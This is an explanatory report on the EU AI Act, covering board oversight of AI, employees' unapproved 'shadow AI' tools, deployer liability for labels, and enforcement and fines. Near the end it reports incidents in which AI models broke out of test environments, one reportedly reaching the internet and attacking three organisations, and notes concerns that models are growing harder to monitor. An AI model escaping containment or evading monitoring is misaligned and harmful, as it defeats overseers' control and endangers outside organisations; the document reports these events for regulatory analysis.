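The sources disagree more about whether the law gives boards duties than about what boards should do. Freshfields acknowledges that the Act prescribes no particular governance model, but says regulators, investors and the market expect boards to be competent to scrutinise AI. The title of Bernhardt's article refers to "board duties" as though the Act imposed them. The Corporate Governance Institute's *How does the EU AI Act affect my business?* goes further and tells directors that the Act places deployer obligations on "you and your board". This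 is wrong, because the deployer is the company. The institute sells training for directors, who are more likely to buy it if they believe they are personally responsible.

Naming an owner for each system is still sensible advice, since it takes little effort and a company needs one for its AI inventory anyway. Setting risk limits is harder to justify as a general task for boards. DORA requires it of financial firms, but Bouzoukas expects a board to check that thresholds for reporting incidents exist and that staff know them. He does not think it needs to approve each one.

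### How many boards oversee AI

Estimates of the share of companies with board oversight of AI range from 8 per cent to about 70 per cent, depending mainly on which companies researchers examined.

| Measure | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Board oversight of AI | Large European companies, 2026 (Castro and colleagues) | About 70% |
| Board or committee oversight of AI | 2,972 companies worldwide (Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO) | 40% |
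| Board oversight of AI | More than 3,000 U.S. companies (ISS STOXX, cited by Freshfields) | 8% |
| At least one director with AI expertise | S&P 500, the index of large U.S. companies | 13% |
| Boards that regularly discuss AI | Sample not stated | 14% |

The last two figures appear as background in a summary of the study by the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO, and do not describe the study's own 2,972 companies. The 14 per cent is hard to interpret without a sample, and "regularly" could mean at every meeting or once a year.

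The European figure is close to the 68 per cent of STOXX Europe 50 companies that reported board oversight in 2025. The much lower U.S. figure comes from a sample that must include many smaller companies, and it counts only companies that disclose what their boards do. But size does not explain all of the difference. More than half of large companies in continental Europe had an AI policy in 2026, compared with about 21 per cent of companies in the Russell 1000, an index of the largest U.S. firms.

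Practice in Europe has changed quickly. A year earlier, only 20.7 per cent of large European companies had a formal AI policy, and another 18 per cent mentioned AI risks or oversight in their annual reports. Çelikmen found that most companies that described their arrangements had given responsibility for AI to an existing committee, such as audit or risk. Some had a dedicated AI committee, and at many the whole board took responsibility. In her view, most companies outside finance were acting voluntarily, in response to investors and the risks they saw for their own business.

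### Does board oversight improve compliance?

The best argument for involving the board is that AI compliance depends on several departments that do not report to each other. At the retailer, marketing decides which pictures to generate, purchasing signs the contract with the chatbot's supplier, and human resources uses the CV-ranking feature. If the legal department wants labels that marketing dislikes, someone above both has to decide. The board can make one executive responsible and give that person a budget. In the Irish survey, 38 per cent of organisations had not clearly assigned this responsibility to anyone in their leadership.

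The main objection is that boards produce policies and presentations while nobody checks the systems, which Bouzoukas calls "artificial intelligence theater". Published data suggest that this risk is real. About 1,189 of the 2,972 companies in the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO study reported board or committee oversight, but only about 369 had a policy to ensure that a human oversees AI systems. At least 820 of the companies with board or committee oversight, or 69 per cent, therefore reported no such policy.

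Policies also often fail to reach the staff who need them. Fowler, in *New data reveals AI governance gap between policy and practice*, analysed an earlier sample of 1,000 companies. Of those with an AI strategy, 76 per cent reported oversight by management, but only 41 per cent made their AI policies available to employees or required employees to acknowledge them. A marketing assistant who has never seen the retailer's rules on labels is unlikely to follow them, even if the board often discusses AI.

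Because these figures come from company disclosures, the true share with controls may be higher. None of the studies tests whether companies with board oversight are more likely than similar companies without it to label their deep fakes or tell customers about their chatbots. Even if they were more likely to, the reason might be that they were larger and had more lawyers.

Naming the board in law may not quickly change how a company governs AI, though the evidence from the finance sector is weak. In the first half of 2025, just after DORA began to apply, 24.1 per cent of large European financial institutions had a formal AI policy, only slightly above the average for all sectors and well below the 54.6 per cent in communications. But DORA does not require an AI policy, and boards had had only a few months to react.

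Boeing's experience suggests that oversight can protect directors without preventing the failure they are supposed to watch for. The board had a safety committee when the door plug blew out. The committee may have prevented other accidents, and having it probably helped the directors in court, but a committee depends on what the factory reports to it. With AI, even technically trained executives may be unable to explain how a system works. Bouzoukas points out that this makes it harder for directors to show that they were properly informed.

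A board can reduce the risk of theatre by asking for results instead of assurances. Bouzoukas suggests figures on the company's AI systems, its controls and its incidents. The retailer's executive could report twice a year on:

- the number of AI systems in use, and which of them will be high-risk
- whether the chatbot's notice appeared each time someone tested it
- how many AI-written safety articles the company published, and how many had a recorded review
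- any adverts that went out without a required label, and any letters from authorities.

If the report shows 40 articles and 37 recorded reviews, a director can ask about the other three without knowing how a language model works. Internal audit could check a few of the reviews to see whether someone really examined the facts.

In a small company, the only director may also run the business and choose its software, so a separate committee would add nothing. The director could personally test any chatbot the company uses and keep a dated note of the result.

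## Is a company responsible when employees use AI tools it has not approved?

A company is usually responsible for what its employees do with AI at work, even if it never approved the tool. Data protection law is fairly clear on this, but the AI Act is not. The Act's duties for deployers apply only to a person or organisation that uses an AI system "under its authority", and no court appears to have decided whether a company has authority over a tool it did not choose. The better view is that it has authority if an employee uses the tool for the company's work and managers knew about this or made no serious effort to prevent it.

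Recent surveys in Germany and Austria suggest that about three in ten people who use AI at work use tools that their employer did not provide or does not know about. A company's AI inventory will usually omit these tools, and so will any board report based on it.

### What counts as shadow AI

The law firm Magnusson calls generative AI tools "shadow AI" when employees use them without the knowledge, approval or control of their employer or its IT department. Most are ordinary products such as public chatbots, browser plug-ins, translation engines and coding assistants. Even a product the company pays for can become shadow AI. If the clothing retailer buys the business version of a chatbot but an employee uses a free private account for it, the retailer's contract and security settings do not cover what the employee types.

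A manager may know about an AI tool that nobody has approved, and a company may allow a tool that it does not provide. Surveys differ in whether they measure knowledge, approval or control, which explains much of the difference between their results.

### How common it is

The most useful recent figures come from Germany. *Schatten-KI* (Engels and Hammermann, 2026), a study for the German Economic Institute, covers employees who already use AI for work. *Schatten-KI in Deutschland* (2026), a press release, reports a survey by the IT company Tieto, and medianet's *Schattendasein* (2026) reports Tieto's Austrian survey. *Künstliche Intelligenz wird produktiver eingeschätzt, wenn sie in Betriebsabläufe integriert ist* (2026), from the research institute of Germany's Federal Employment Agency (IAB), describes a much larger but older survey. Bitkom's *Beschäftigte nutzen vermehrt Schatten-KI*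 (2025) reports a survey of companies instead of workers.

The largest international study, by the University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG, covered more than 48,000 people, including over 32,000 workers, according to the university's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025). Automation Magazine reports figures from WalkMe, a software vendor.

| Survey | Who answered | What it measured | Result |
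|---|---|---|---|
| Engels and Hammermann | German employees who use AI at work; published September 2026 | Tools the employer did not provide | 29% |
| Tieto Germany (vendor) | More than 750 workers; published October 2026 | Secret use at work | 20% |
| Tieto Austria (vendor) | Workers, number not reported; published September 2026 | Use without the employer's knowledge | 17% |
| IAB | About 9,400 German employees; 2024 | Any use of AI at work; use of a tool the employer introduced | Two thirds; one in five |
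| Bitkom | 604 German companies; summer 2025 | Employees' use of private AI tools | Widespread in 8%, isolated cases in 17%, suspected in 17% |
| University of Melbourne and KPMG | Over 32,000 workers in 47 countries; November 2024 to January 2025 | Inappropriate use of AI at work | Almost half |
| WalkMe (vendor) | Employees, number and country not reported; 2026 | Use of unsanctioned tools | Almost half |

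The results of the three surveys from autumn 2026 are closer than they appear. Tieto's percentages are shares of all workers, including those who never use AI. In Germany 40 per cent of workers did not use AI, so the 20 per cent who used it secretly were a third of the users. In Austria 42 per cent did not use it, and secret users were 29 per cent of those who did. The Austrian share is almost the same as Engels and Hammermann's figure, although a tool the employer did not provide is not necessarily used secretly.

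In a survey published in April 2026, Bitkom (2026) found that 265 of 550 working people in Germany, or 48 per cent, used AI at work. If 29 per cent of them used tools their employer had not provided, that is about 14 per cent of all workers. A reasonable estimate for Germany is therefore between one in seven and one in five workers. The news report *IW-Studie* (2026) applied the 29 per cent to all employees, which roughly doubles the result.

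The figures of almost half measure something broader than unapproved use or come from weaker sources. Melbourne Business School reports that almost half of workers who use AI admit to using it inappropriately, which can include careless use of an approved tool. Benefits and Pensions Monitor's *Are your employees lying to you?* (2025) reports that more than half conceal their use of AI, often by presenting its output as their own work. An employee can do that with a chatbot the company pays for. WalkMe sells software for managing how staff use digital tools, so it benefits if companies worry about unapproved ones.

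IAB describes the AI use outside the one in five as informal, meaning that employees started it on their own initiative. Many employers may have known about it and had no objection, so informal use was not necessarily hidden.

Bitkom's survey has the opposite weakness, since managers can only report what they know or suspect. The share of companies reporting widespread use of private AI tools doubled from 4 per cent in 2024 to 8 per cent in 2025. According to Bitkom's *Erstmals nutzt die Mehrheit der Unternehmen KI* (2026), 57 per cent of German companies now use AI, compared with 36 per cent a year earlier. Wider adoption could have reduced shadow AI by giving more employees an official tool, or increased it by making AI more familiar.

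IBM's annual study of data breaches is the usual source for the damage that shadow AI causes. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reports that shadow AI was involved in 43 per cent of security incidents, more than twice the previous year's share, and that more than two thirds of organisations had no process to limit it. All 602 organisations in the study had suffered a data breach, so the figures do not describe companies in general. Shadow AI can also be involved in an incident without causing it. IBM sells products to prevent such incidents and advertises some of them below its summary of the results, *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026).

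Network logs could reveal secret AI use that employees may not admit to, but they may miss use on personal devices. The International Bar Association's *Mitigating the risks of ‘shadow AI’* notes that employees tend to use these tools on their own devices.

### What "under its authority" means

The AI Act does not define "authority". Under the European Commission's test, authority belongs to whoever takes responsibility for the decision to deploy the system and for how people use it, including what they do with its output. A company can leave these decisions to separate departments or group companies and still have authority. The same test determines whether a brand or its agency must label an advert.

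When employees or freelancers act under a company's instructions and control, the company is the deployer, and they are not separate deployers. It is less clear who the deployer is when freelancers use their own tools. Suppose the retailer hires a copywriter who works from home and uses a private chatbot subscription. If the retailer specifies how the copywriter should use AI, the retailer is probably the deployer. If it only orders an article and lets the copywriter decide how to produce it, the copywriter is probably the deployer, like an advertising agency that makes its own decisions about AI.

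The Commission's passages on employees and freelancers do not cover someone who uses an AI tool against instructions or without instructions. In those cases, either the company or the employee may be the deployer.

### Arguments that the employer is the deployer

The Commission's explanation of private use supports treating the employer as the deployer. The Act exempts individuals only when their use is both personal and non-professional. Anyone who uses AI on behalf of a professional deployer falls under that deployer's transparency duties. An employee who makes an advert for a retailer is working on the retailer's behalf, whichever account they use, and the retailer benefits.

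TechRadar's *Shadow AI is a security problem* states that any organisation whose employees use AI has a deployer's obligations, even if it never approved the systems. Taylor Wessing (2025) also assumed that the employer can be responsible, warning companies that employees' unauthorised use of AI could lead to fines under the AI Act.

The Act's purpose supports the same conclusion. A customer who mistakes a generated picture for a photograph is just as misled whether or not the retailer approved the software. If companies were responsible only for tools they had approved, a company could avoid its labelling duties by approving none and letting employees use whatever they liked.

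### Arguments that it is not

The main difficulty is how "deployer" is defined. A company that has banned a tool did not decide to deploy it and has not accepted responsibility for how anyone uses it. The Commission's rule that employees are not separate deployers also depends on their following the company's instructions, so an employee who ignores them may fall outside the rule.

Freshfields considers it unclear whether a company is the deployer when it permits staff to use freely available AI in a browser, such as a translation tool. If the company merely allows or tolerates this, employees arguably do not use the tool under its authority. If the tool is integral to their work or the company's operations, that suggests they do. It should be even less clear that the company is the deployer when it has forbidden the tool.

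A company cannot label a picture as AI-generated if it does not know that AI was used. This practical objection is a better argument for leniency than for having no duty at all, because the company can ask its staff how they made a picture before publishing it.

### Which side is more convincing

If the employer is not the deployer, the employee probably is. The Act's definition of a deployer includes individuals, and the exemption for private use does not cover work. A junior marketer would then personally have a legal duty to label the retailer's advert. The Act does not rule this out, but it fits poorly with the Commission's general approach, which places the duty on the company rather than its staff.

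A court would probably look at what the company knew and did. The table gives the likely outcome for the retailer in different situations.

| Situation | Is the retailer the deployer? |
|---|---|
| Staff regularly use private accounts for their work, with permission | Very likely |
| A manager knows about the tool and does not object | Likely |
| The retailer has no rules on AI and nobody has asked | Probably |
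| The retailer bans the tool, offers another and checks, but an employee evades the ban | Uncertain |
| An employee uses AI on a work laptop for a private business | No |

According to medianet, 19 per cent of employers in Austria knowingly accept some risk and allow shadow AI, the use of AI tools the company has not approved. An employer that knowingly allows a tool will find it hard to argue that it made no decision about it.

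### Four cases under different laws

The AI Act is only one of the laws that apply when an employee uses an unapproved tool, and often not the most important one. The employees in the four cases below all work for the clothing retailer.

| Employee | AI Act | Data protection law | Confidentiality | Employment law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketer who publishes a deep fake | Missing label | Applies if the picture uses a real person | Applies if the marketer uploads an unreleased design | Possible breach of staff rules |
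| Press officer who posts unreviewed text | Missing label | Applies if the text or prompt contains personal data | Applies if the prompt contains unpublished plans | Possible breach of staff rules |
| Recruiter who ranks applicants | High-risk duties from December 2027 | Applies to every CV | Applies to applicants' documents | Discrimination claims; works council rights |
| Engineer who pastes in customer data | Almost nothing | Applies in full | Customer contracts and trade secrets | Discipline, within limits |

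The retailer can discipline an employee who breaks its rules, but doing so does not remove its own liability to customers or authorities. It may struggle to justify a dismissal if managers had tolerated the same tool for months. German courts limit how much an employer can recover from an employee who made a careless mistake at work.

### The marketer's deep fake

The marketer uses a private account on an image generator to make a picture of an invented but realistic person wearing the retailer's coat, then posts it on the retailer's social media page without a label.

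If the retailer is the deployer, it has broken Article 50(4). It employs the marketer to make adverts and controls the page where this one appeared, so it differs from a platform that only shows content made by outsiders.

Once the retailer discovers how the marketer made the picture, it should label the picture or take it down. A late label does not undo the breach, but it informs later viewers.

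Other laws, including consumer law on misleading advertising, apply regardless of who the deployer is. If the marketer based the invented person on a photograph of a real person, the real person may have claims under data protection law and rules on the use of their image. CMS also warns that an organisation may face a copyright claim if employees put protected works, such as someone else's photograph, into an AI tool.

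### The press officer's text

If a press officer uses a private chatbot to write a statement about a recall of children's hoodies and posts it without checking it, the statement needs a label saying it is AI-generated. This is because it concerns consumer safety and nobody reviewed it.

This duty does not depend on whether the retailer had approved the tool. If the statement had qualified for the exemption for reviewed text, the retailer could have omitted the label even though the press officer had broken an internal rule. A text from an approved chatbot still needs a label if nobody reviews it.

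The larger risk may be that the chatbot's text is wrong. If it includes a made-up batch number, parents may keep a dangerous hoodie and return a safe one, and the retailer could be liable. The press officer may also breach confidentiality by entering details of the recall before the retailer has announced it, since the chatbot's maker may store them.

### The recruiter's ranking

Suppose a retailer's recruiter pastes 80 CVs into a consumer chatbot and has it rank the applicants. The AI Act requires little of the retailer until the high-risk rules start to apply in December 2027. Deployers will then have to tell applicants if they use a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about them. TechRadar gives CV screening with an unapproved consumer tool as an example of use that could bring a company under the high-risk rules.

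The retailer could even acquire a provider's duties. Under Article 25, a company takes on these duties if it changes the intended purpose of an existing system so that the system becomes high-risk. It is debatable whether one recruiter's prompt changes a chatbot's purpose, but the argument that it has changed would be much stronger if the whole department used a standard set of ranking instructions.

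The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies. It requires the retailer to have a legal basis for using applicants' data and to tell applicants who receives it. It also restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone. The retailer may break this rule if the recruiter rejects everyone below tenth place without reading their CVs. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A ranking that largely determines who gets an interview is similar.

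Applicants can also sue for discrimination if the chatbot ranks women or older people lower. The retailer would struggle to defend itself, because the evidence would be in the recruiter's private account and the chatbot might rank the same applicants differently the next day.

### The engineer's customer data

The engineer pastes 2,000 customer records into a private chatbot to find an error in the retailer's order system. This is probably the most serious of the four cases today. Article 50 still does not apply, because the harm comes from what the engineer put into the tool.

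CMS states that under UK and EU law, organisations remain responsible for how personal data is processed, even when an employee uses an unauthorised tool. An employee who takes data for private purposes can become responsible in their own right, but the engineer was trying to fix the retailer's software. The newsletter The Closing Window gives the example of an employee in Munich who pastes a Belgian customer's email address into ChatGPT on a server in Virginia. The GDPR applies even though the AI Act imposes few or no duties for most such tools.

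The retailer has given the data to an outside company without the contract that the GDPR requires when another firm processes data on its behalf. It may also have to report a data breach to the authority within 72 hours of learning of it, unless the incident is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The engineer needs to be able to report the mistake without fear, because the retailer cannot limit the damage until it knows what happened.

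According to the AI vendor Locai (2026), the Pennsylvania bank CB Financial Services notified the U.S. securities regulator in May 2026 that an employee's use of an unauthorised AI tool had exposed customers' names and social security numbers. Locai calls this the first such filing by a public company.

If the engineer had pasted in secret source code instead, the retailer could also have weakened the code's legal protection. EU law protects a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, and a company with no rules on AI will find it hard to show that it took such steps.

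### Approved tools

Giving employees a good approved tool is the most promising remedy, but the evidence that it reduces shadow AI is indirect. Engels and Hammermann interpret shadow AI as a sign of demand, which suggests that employees would use an official tool if they had one. According to Bitkom, only 26 per cent of German companies provided access to generative AI in 2025, and another 17 per cent planned to.

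IAB found that almost 45 per cent of employees whose employer had introduced their AI tool used AI regularly, compared with 30 per cent of all users. They also received training more often and reported larger gains in the quantity and quality of their work. These gains are employees' own estimates, and the comparison mixes different kinds of tools. Employers more often introduce specialised systems, for example for diagnosis or video, while informal use is mainly for text and language.

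However, the same survey suggests that approved tools do not fully replace unapproved ones. Workers in information and communication technology were by far the most likely to use AI that their employer had introduced, but informal use was also especially high in their industry. An employee may use the company's chatbot for email and a private one for a task that the company's chatbot does badly.

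Employees also have to know which tools they may use. In WalkMe's survey, 34 per cent did not know which AI tools their employer had approved. A short, easy-to-find list, with a quick way to request additions, addresses this at little cost. Högemann, Hauff and Thomas (2026) propose a framework to help German companies limit unapproved tools while letting staff benefit from AI, but they do not test which measures work.

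An approved tool reduces the harm from the unapproved use it replaces, even if it does not end shadow AI. The retailer can sign a data processing contract with the supplier, forbid the supplier to train on customers' data, and list the tool in its own inventory.

### Bans

None of the surveys compares companies that ban AI tools with similar companies that allow them, so there is little evidence on whether bans work. Some employees use AI tools secretly, against what their employer wants or what they assume it wants. They can also easily get around a block on the company's network by using a phone.

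Many of the 42 per cent of Austrian workers who used no AI said this was because they lacked guidelines or distrusted the results. Missing or unclear rules may therefore deter cautious employees from using AI while less cautious ones keep using it.

A narrow ban is easier to justify and to follow. The retailer could forbid staff to enter customer data, CVs or unreleased designs into any tool not on its list, but let them use a public chatbot to improve the wording of a harmless email. A ban also helps the retailer argue that it had no authority over a tool, but the written rule may count for little if managers ignore obvious breaches.

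### Training

Training does not necessarily reduce shadow AI. Engels and Hammermann found that shadow AI was most common where employers promoted AI skills. They attribute this to employees having learned what AI can do and wanting to use it. But companies with keen AI users may be more likely to offer training, so the finding does not prove that training causes shadow AI.

Companies still have to support AI literacy under Article 4, and training could make shadow AI less harmful even if more employees use it. For example, engineers could learn to replace customers' names with invented ones before using a chatbot. The surveys do not measure whether training reduces harm. Teaching AI skills also differs from telling employees the rules, and only 21 per cent of those in WalkMe's survey had received a warning about their employer's AI policies.

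An employer that trains people to use AI should therefore give them an approved tool at the same time. Otherwise the training encourages employees to use AI when they can only do so through private accounts.

### Monitoring

According to medianet, 46 per cent of employers in Austria use technical measures to check for unauthorised AI tools. The article does not report how much unauthorised use they found or whether it fell afterwards.

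The law limits how far an employer can go in monitoring staff. In Germany, the Works Constitution Act gives the works council, which employees elect to represent them, a say over technical systems that can monitor staff. The vendor Contboxx argues that this almost always covers AI tools. The Hamburg labour court took a narrower view in January 2024, when it rejected a works council's objection to ChatGPT. Employees used the tool through private accounts, and the employer could not see their data. But software that records which AI sites employees visit can clearly monitor them, so a German retailer would need to involve its works council before installing it.

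Data protection law also requires the retailer to tell employees about monitoring and to keep it proportionate. Counting visits to AI websites by department is easier to justify than reading what individuals type. The counts can show which departments lack a suitable tool, which may be all the retailer needs to know.

Monitoring also changes the retailer's legal position. Once a report shows that half the marketing department uses a private image generator, the retailer can no longer say it did not know. If it then does nothing, it starts to look as if it has permitted the use.

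### Checks before publication

For the duties in Article 50(4), the retailer can check what it publishes instead of trying to find every tool. It could require the person who uploads a picture to state whether anyone used AI to make or alter it, and have someone with relevant knowledge review every text on product safety, whoever or whatever wrote it. The review would have caught the press officer's statement without any monitoring. The upload question would have caught the marketer's deep fake only if the marketer had answered honestly, which is more likely if admitting to an unapproved tool leads to a label rather than a formal warning.

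Such checks don't prevent the harm in the recruiter's and engineer's cases, because it occurs when the employee enters the data. The retailer can reduce that risk by limiting who can export customer records and CVs, which also helps with tools it does not know about.

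## What enforcement do companies face?

National authorities enforce most of Article 50, and the Commission's AI Office enforces the rules on general-purpose AI models. The maximum fine for breaching either set of rules is normally €15 million or 3 per cent of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. By 6 December 2026 no authority had announced such a fine. The AI Office had sent formal questions to model makers, while many countries were late setting up the authorities that would check an ordinary company's labels.

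### Who enforces which rules

National market surveillance authorities, which check whether products on their country's market comply with EU law, supervise most companies' compliance with Article 50. The AI Office supervises the makers of general-purpose models. The Omnibus also extended its supervision to most AI systems whose provider made the underlying model.

According to the European Commission's guidelines, the AI Office enforces two provider duties for those systems: the chatbot notice and the marking of output. It enforces the deployer's duties, such as labelling deep fakes, only if the company that made the model and the system also uses the system.

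| Possible breach | Who enforces |
|---|---|
| A supplier's chatbot, built on another company's model, does not identify itself as an AI | National authority |
| OpenAI's own chatbot does not identify itself as an AI | AI Office |
| An advertising agency uses Google's image generator and publishes a deep fake without a label | National authority |
| Google does the same for its own advertising | AI Office |
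| A model maker publishes no summary of its training data | AI Office |

### Which countries had their authorities ready

Member states had to name their authorities by 2 August 2025, a year before the transparency duties began. They also had to choose one as a single point of contact for the public and other governments. In March 2026, seven months after the deadline, the Commission's list of contact points covered only eight of the 27 countries, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). The list is a rough measure of readiness, because a country may have chosen its authorities without notifying the Commission, or notified it before giving the authorities any power to investigate and fine.

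Ireland named its enforcement authorities months before its parliament considered the law to support them. Euronews (2025) reported that the government designated about 15 authorities in September 2025 and said Ireland was among the few countries fully ready to enforce the rules. But the government did not approve publication of the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill, which is meant to support enforcement of the Act, until 17 June 2026. The lower house passed the bill on 30 June, and according to McCann FitzGerald, it was at committee stage in the upper house in July, weeks before the transparency duties began.

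Denmark had not appointed a national supervisor by 6 August 2026, four days after the transparency duties began, so Danes had no national body to complain to, according to B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026). The deadline for naming a supervisor had passed a year earlier. Cyprus gave all supervision to its Commissioner of Communications, while Finland divided it among several authorities, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a reference site on the Act.

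There appears to be no published count of how many countries had working authorities in December 2026. Some had evidently begun market surveillance, because *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that member states compared their experience of it at an AI Board meeting on 18 November. The Commission can open an infringement procedure against a country that names no authority, according to its *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act*.

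A company gains little legal protection from its own country's delay. Article 50 applies directly, without a national law. An authority that starts work in 2027 may still be able to investigate an advert from 2026, depending on national time limits. A company that sells in several countries may also hear from another country's authority first.

### How to calculate the maximum fine

For most companies, the ceiling is the higher of two amounts:

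ceiling = €15 million or 3% × worldwide annual turnover

Turnover is measured over the preceding financial year. The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million, so the percentage sets the ceiling only for companies with a higher turnover. For small and medium-sized enterprises, the ceiling is instead the lower amount. EU law generally defines these enterprises as firms with fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover of up to €50 million or a balance sheet of up to €43 million.

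Suppose the clothing retailer has a turnover of €2 billion and fails to label its article on children's clothes. Its advertising agency, a small firm with a turnover of €20 million, fails to label the advert that shows the synthetic model. A furniture chain with 1,000 employees and a turnover of €200 million makes the same mistake as the agency.

| Company | 3% of turnover | Ceiling | Ceiling as a share of turnover |
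|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing retailer | €60 million | €60 million | 3% |
| Furniture chain | €6 million | €15 million | 7.5% |
| Advertising agency | €600,000 | €600,000 | 3% |

The furniture chain faces the highest maximum fine relative to its size, because it is too big for the small-firm rule and its turnover is too low for the percentage-based cap to exceed the fixed one.

The Omnibus extended relief on fines to small mid-caps, which are too large to count as small or medium-sized enterprises but employ fewer than 750 people. The guidelines leave the extent of that relief less clear. They mention the lower ceiling only for small and medium-sized enterprises, and for small mid-caps they state only that authorities must consider the firm's interests and economic viability. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million could face a maximum fine of €3 million or €15 million, depending on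 whether the lower ceiling applies, so it should check the amended Article 99 before relying on the lower figure.

Model makers face the same maximum fine of 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million under Article 101. In the original Act, that article set no lower maximum for small firms.

These are maximum amounts. An authority has to set each fine case by case, considering how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, whether the company acted intentionally or carelessly, and how well it cooperated. A missing label that the retailer adds the same day should cost far less than €60 million, but nobody can say how much less because no decisions have been published.

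### Why the 7 per cent figure does not apply to missing labels

The Act sets a separate maximum fine of €35 million or 7 per cent of turnover for the practices it bans. A company that omits a required label or chatbot notice breaches Article 50, which falls in the 3 per cent tier of fines.

The same kind of technology can fall into either tier. If the clothing retailer used a camera to read its cashiers' emotions, it would generally break the ban on emotion recognition at work and could be fined up to €140 million. If it used a camera to estimate customers' ages without a notice at the door, the maximum fine would be €60 million. A deep fake can also fall into the higher tier if it is an intimate image of a real person who did not consent. Such images have been banned since 2 December 2026, and labelling them does not make them lawful.

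A third ceiling, €7.5 million or 1 per cent, applies to companies that give national authorities incorrect or misleading information.

### The steps of a national case

Suppose a parent reads the retailer's article on drawstrings in children's hoodies, suspects that a chatbot wrote it, and finds no label. A case could then go as follows:

1. The parent complains to the national authority. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach may do so, including a competitor, and the authority can also start a case itself.
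2. The authority asks the retailer how it produced the article, who reviewed it and who holds editorial responsibility. A dated record of the review could end the case here.
3. If nobody reviewed the article, the authority can order the retailer to label it or take it down. It must normally hear the company first.
4. The authority can impose a fine, under a procedure that national law lays down. The retailer can challenge the decision in court.

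A provider's case would involve more technical evidence. If the retailer's chatbot supplier had to defend its watermark, the authority could ask for access to test whether it works. In either case, the company could still be fined even if an employee used a tool it had not approved.

### The steps of a case against a model maker

The AI Office can receive complaints through three channels. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, lists one for the public, one for firms that build on a model, and a confidential one for whistleblowers who work with AI providers.

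The AI Office usually begins by sending the model's maker a request for information. If the maker does not answer, the Commission can send a second request, and the maker then risks a fine, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Act also lets the Commission evaluate the model itself (Article 92) and require the maker to correct a breach or reduce a risk (Article 93). The strongest measure is to restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. This could do more damage to a company whose product depends on the model than any fine on the maker, because the product might stop working.

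### The first requests for information

The AI Office first used its powers on 24 August 2026. Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen told Euractiv that some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model. The AI Office also asked how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. It did not write to every provider, because it had already been in close contact with some of them.

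The AI Office sent questions about copyright to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal enquiries. It was therefore checking routine paperwork as well as dangerous capabilities.

Two incidents that summer were more serious. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic said that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reported that on 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told the companies to "get their house in order" and pointed out that the Commission could recall models.

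Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. Uuk writes that it also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

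In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called this an investigation, but in December the Commission said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that formal proceedings could open in December or January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

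### Does the Act cover accidents during testing?

The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Lawyers quoted in October argued that the AI Office therefore cannot act on either incident, since both happened during tests. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

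The case for the exemption is strongest for a model that the company has never sold in the EU. It is much weaker for a model already on sale there, because the maker must assess and reduce systemic risks throughout the model's life. The Commission declined to say which versions of the models were available in the EU, according to Cornelißen.

Enforcement depends on staff as well as legal powers. The AI Office's unit for evaluating models had 36 staff in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). In November, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to use every step from evaluations to fines. They also objected that the strictest duties depend on companies' own declarations, and asked for the capacity to verify them. That objection is reasonable, because a request for information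 mostly produces the company's own account.

### What signing the Transparency Code changes

Signing the Transparency Code has much the same effect as signing the General-Purpose AI Code. Authorities mainly check whether a signatory follows the Code, and they may reduce a fine in light of measures it has carried out. The European Commission warns that companies that don't sign may receive more requests for information or access.

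Signing the Code helps a company only with the marking and labelling duties, and only for the section it signed. It does not help a provider whose chatbot fails to identify itself or a shop that forgets the notice about its camera. A signatory that ignores the Code may be easier to catch, because the authority already has a list of what the company promised.

The difference is probably small for a retailer that publishes a few deep fakes a year, since it can easily show an inspector a clear label. A provider has more to gain, because without the Code it would have to persuade an authority that its watermark is effective, reliable, robust and interoperable, with no recognised benchmark to cite.

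### Enforcement of Article 50 and the 2 December deadline

No national authority had announced an Article 50 investigation, corrective order or fine by 6 December 2026. Authorities may have received complaints, which they need not publish. The lack of cases is weak evidence of how many companies comply, because the duties were four months old and some countries had nobody to enforce them.

The marking rule became easier to enforce on 2 December, when the extra time for older systems ended. Before then, an authority that found an unmarked picture first had to find out whether the generator was on the market before August. Now every generative system covered by the rule must mark its new output. In the September test of ten AI tools, testers found only a visible watermark in Luma's files. If a tool still produced files like these in December, its provider would need to show that they also carry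 a machine-readable mark the testers could not detect.

The date a system reached the market still matters for output from August to December. The law firm Morgan Lewis, which 高 cites, advised providers to document their legal basis for the extension if they used it. A release note or a dated sales contract would help prove that the system qualified.

### Claims under other laws

Consumer and data protection authorities keep their own powers where their laws also apply, and their fines can be larger. The maximum fine for serious breaches of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, is €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For the clothing retailer, that maximum is €80 million, compared with €60 million for a missing label.

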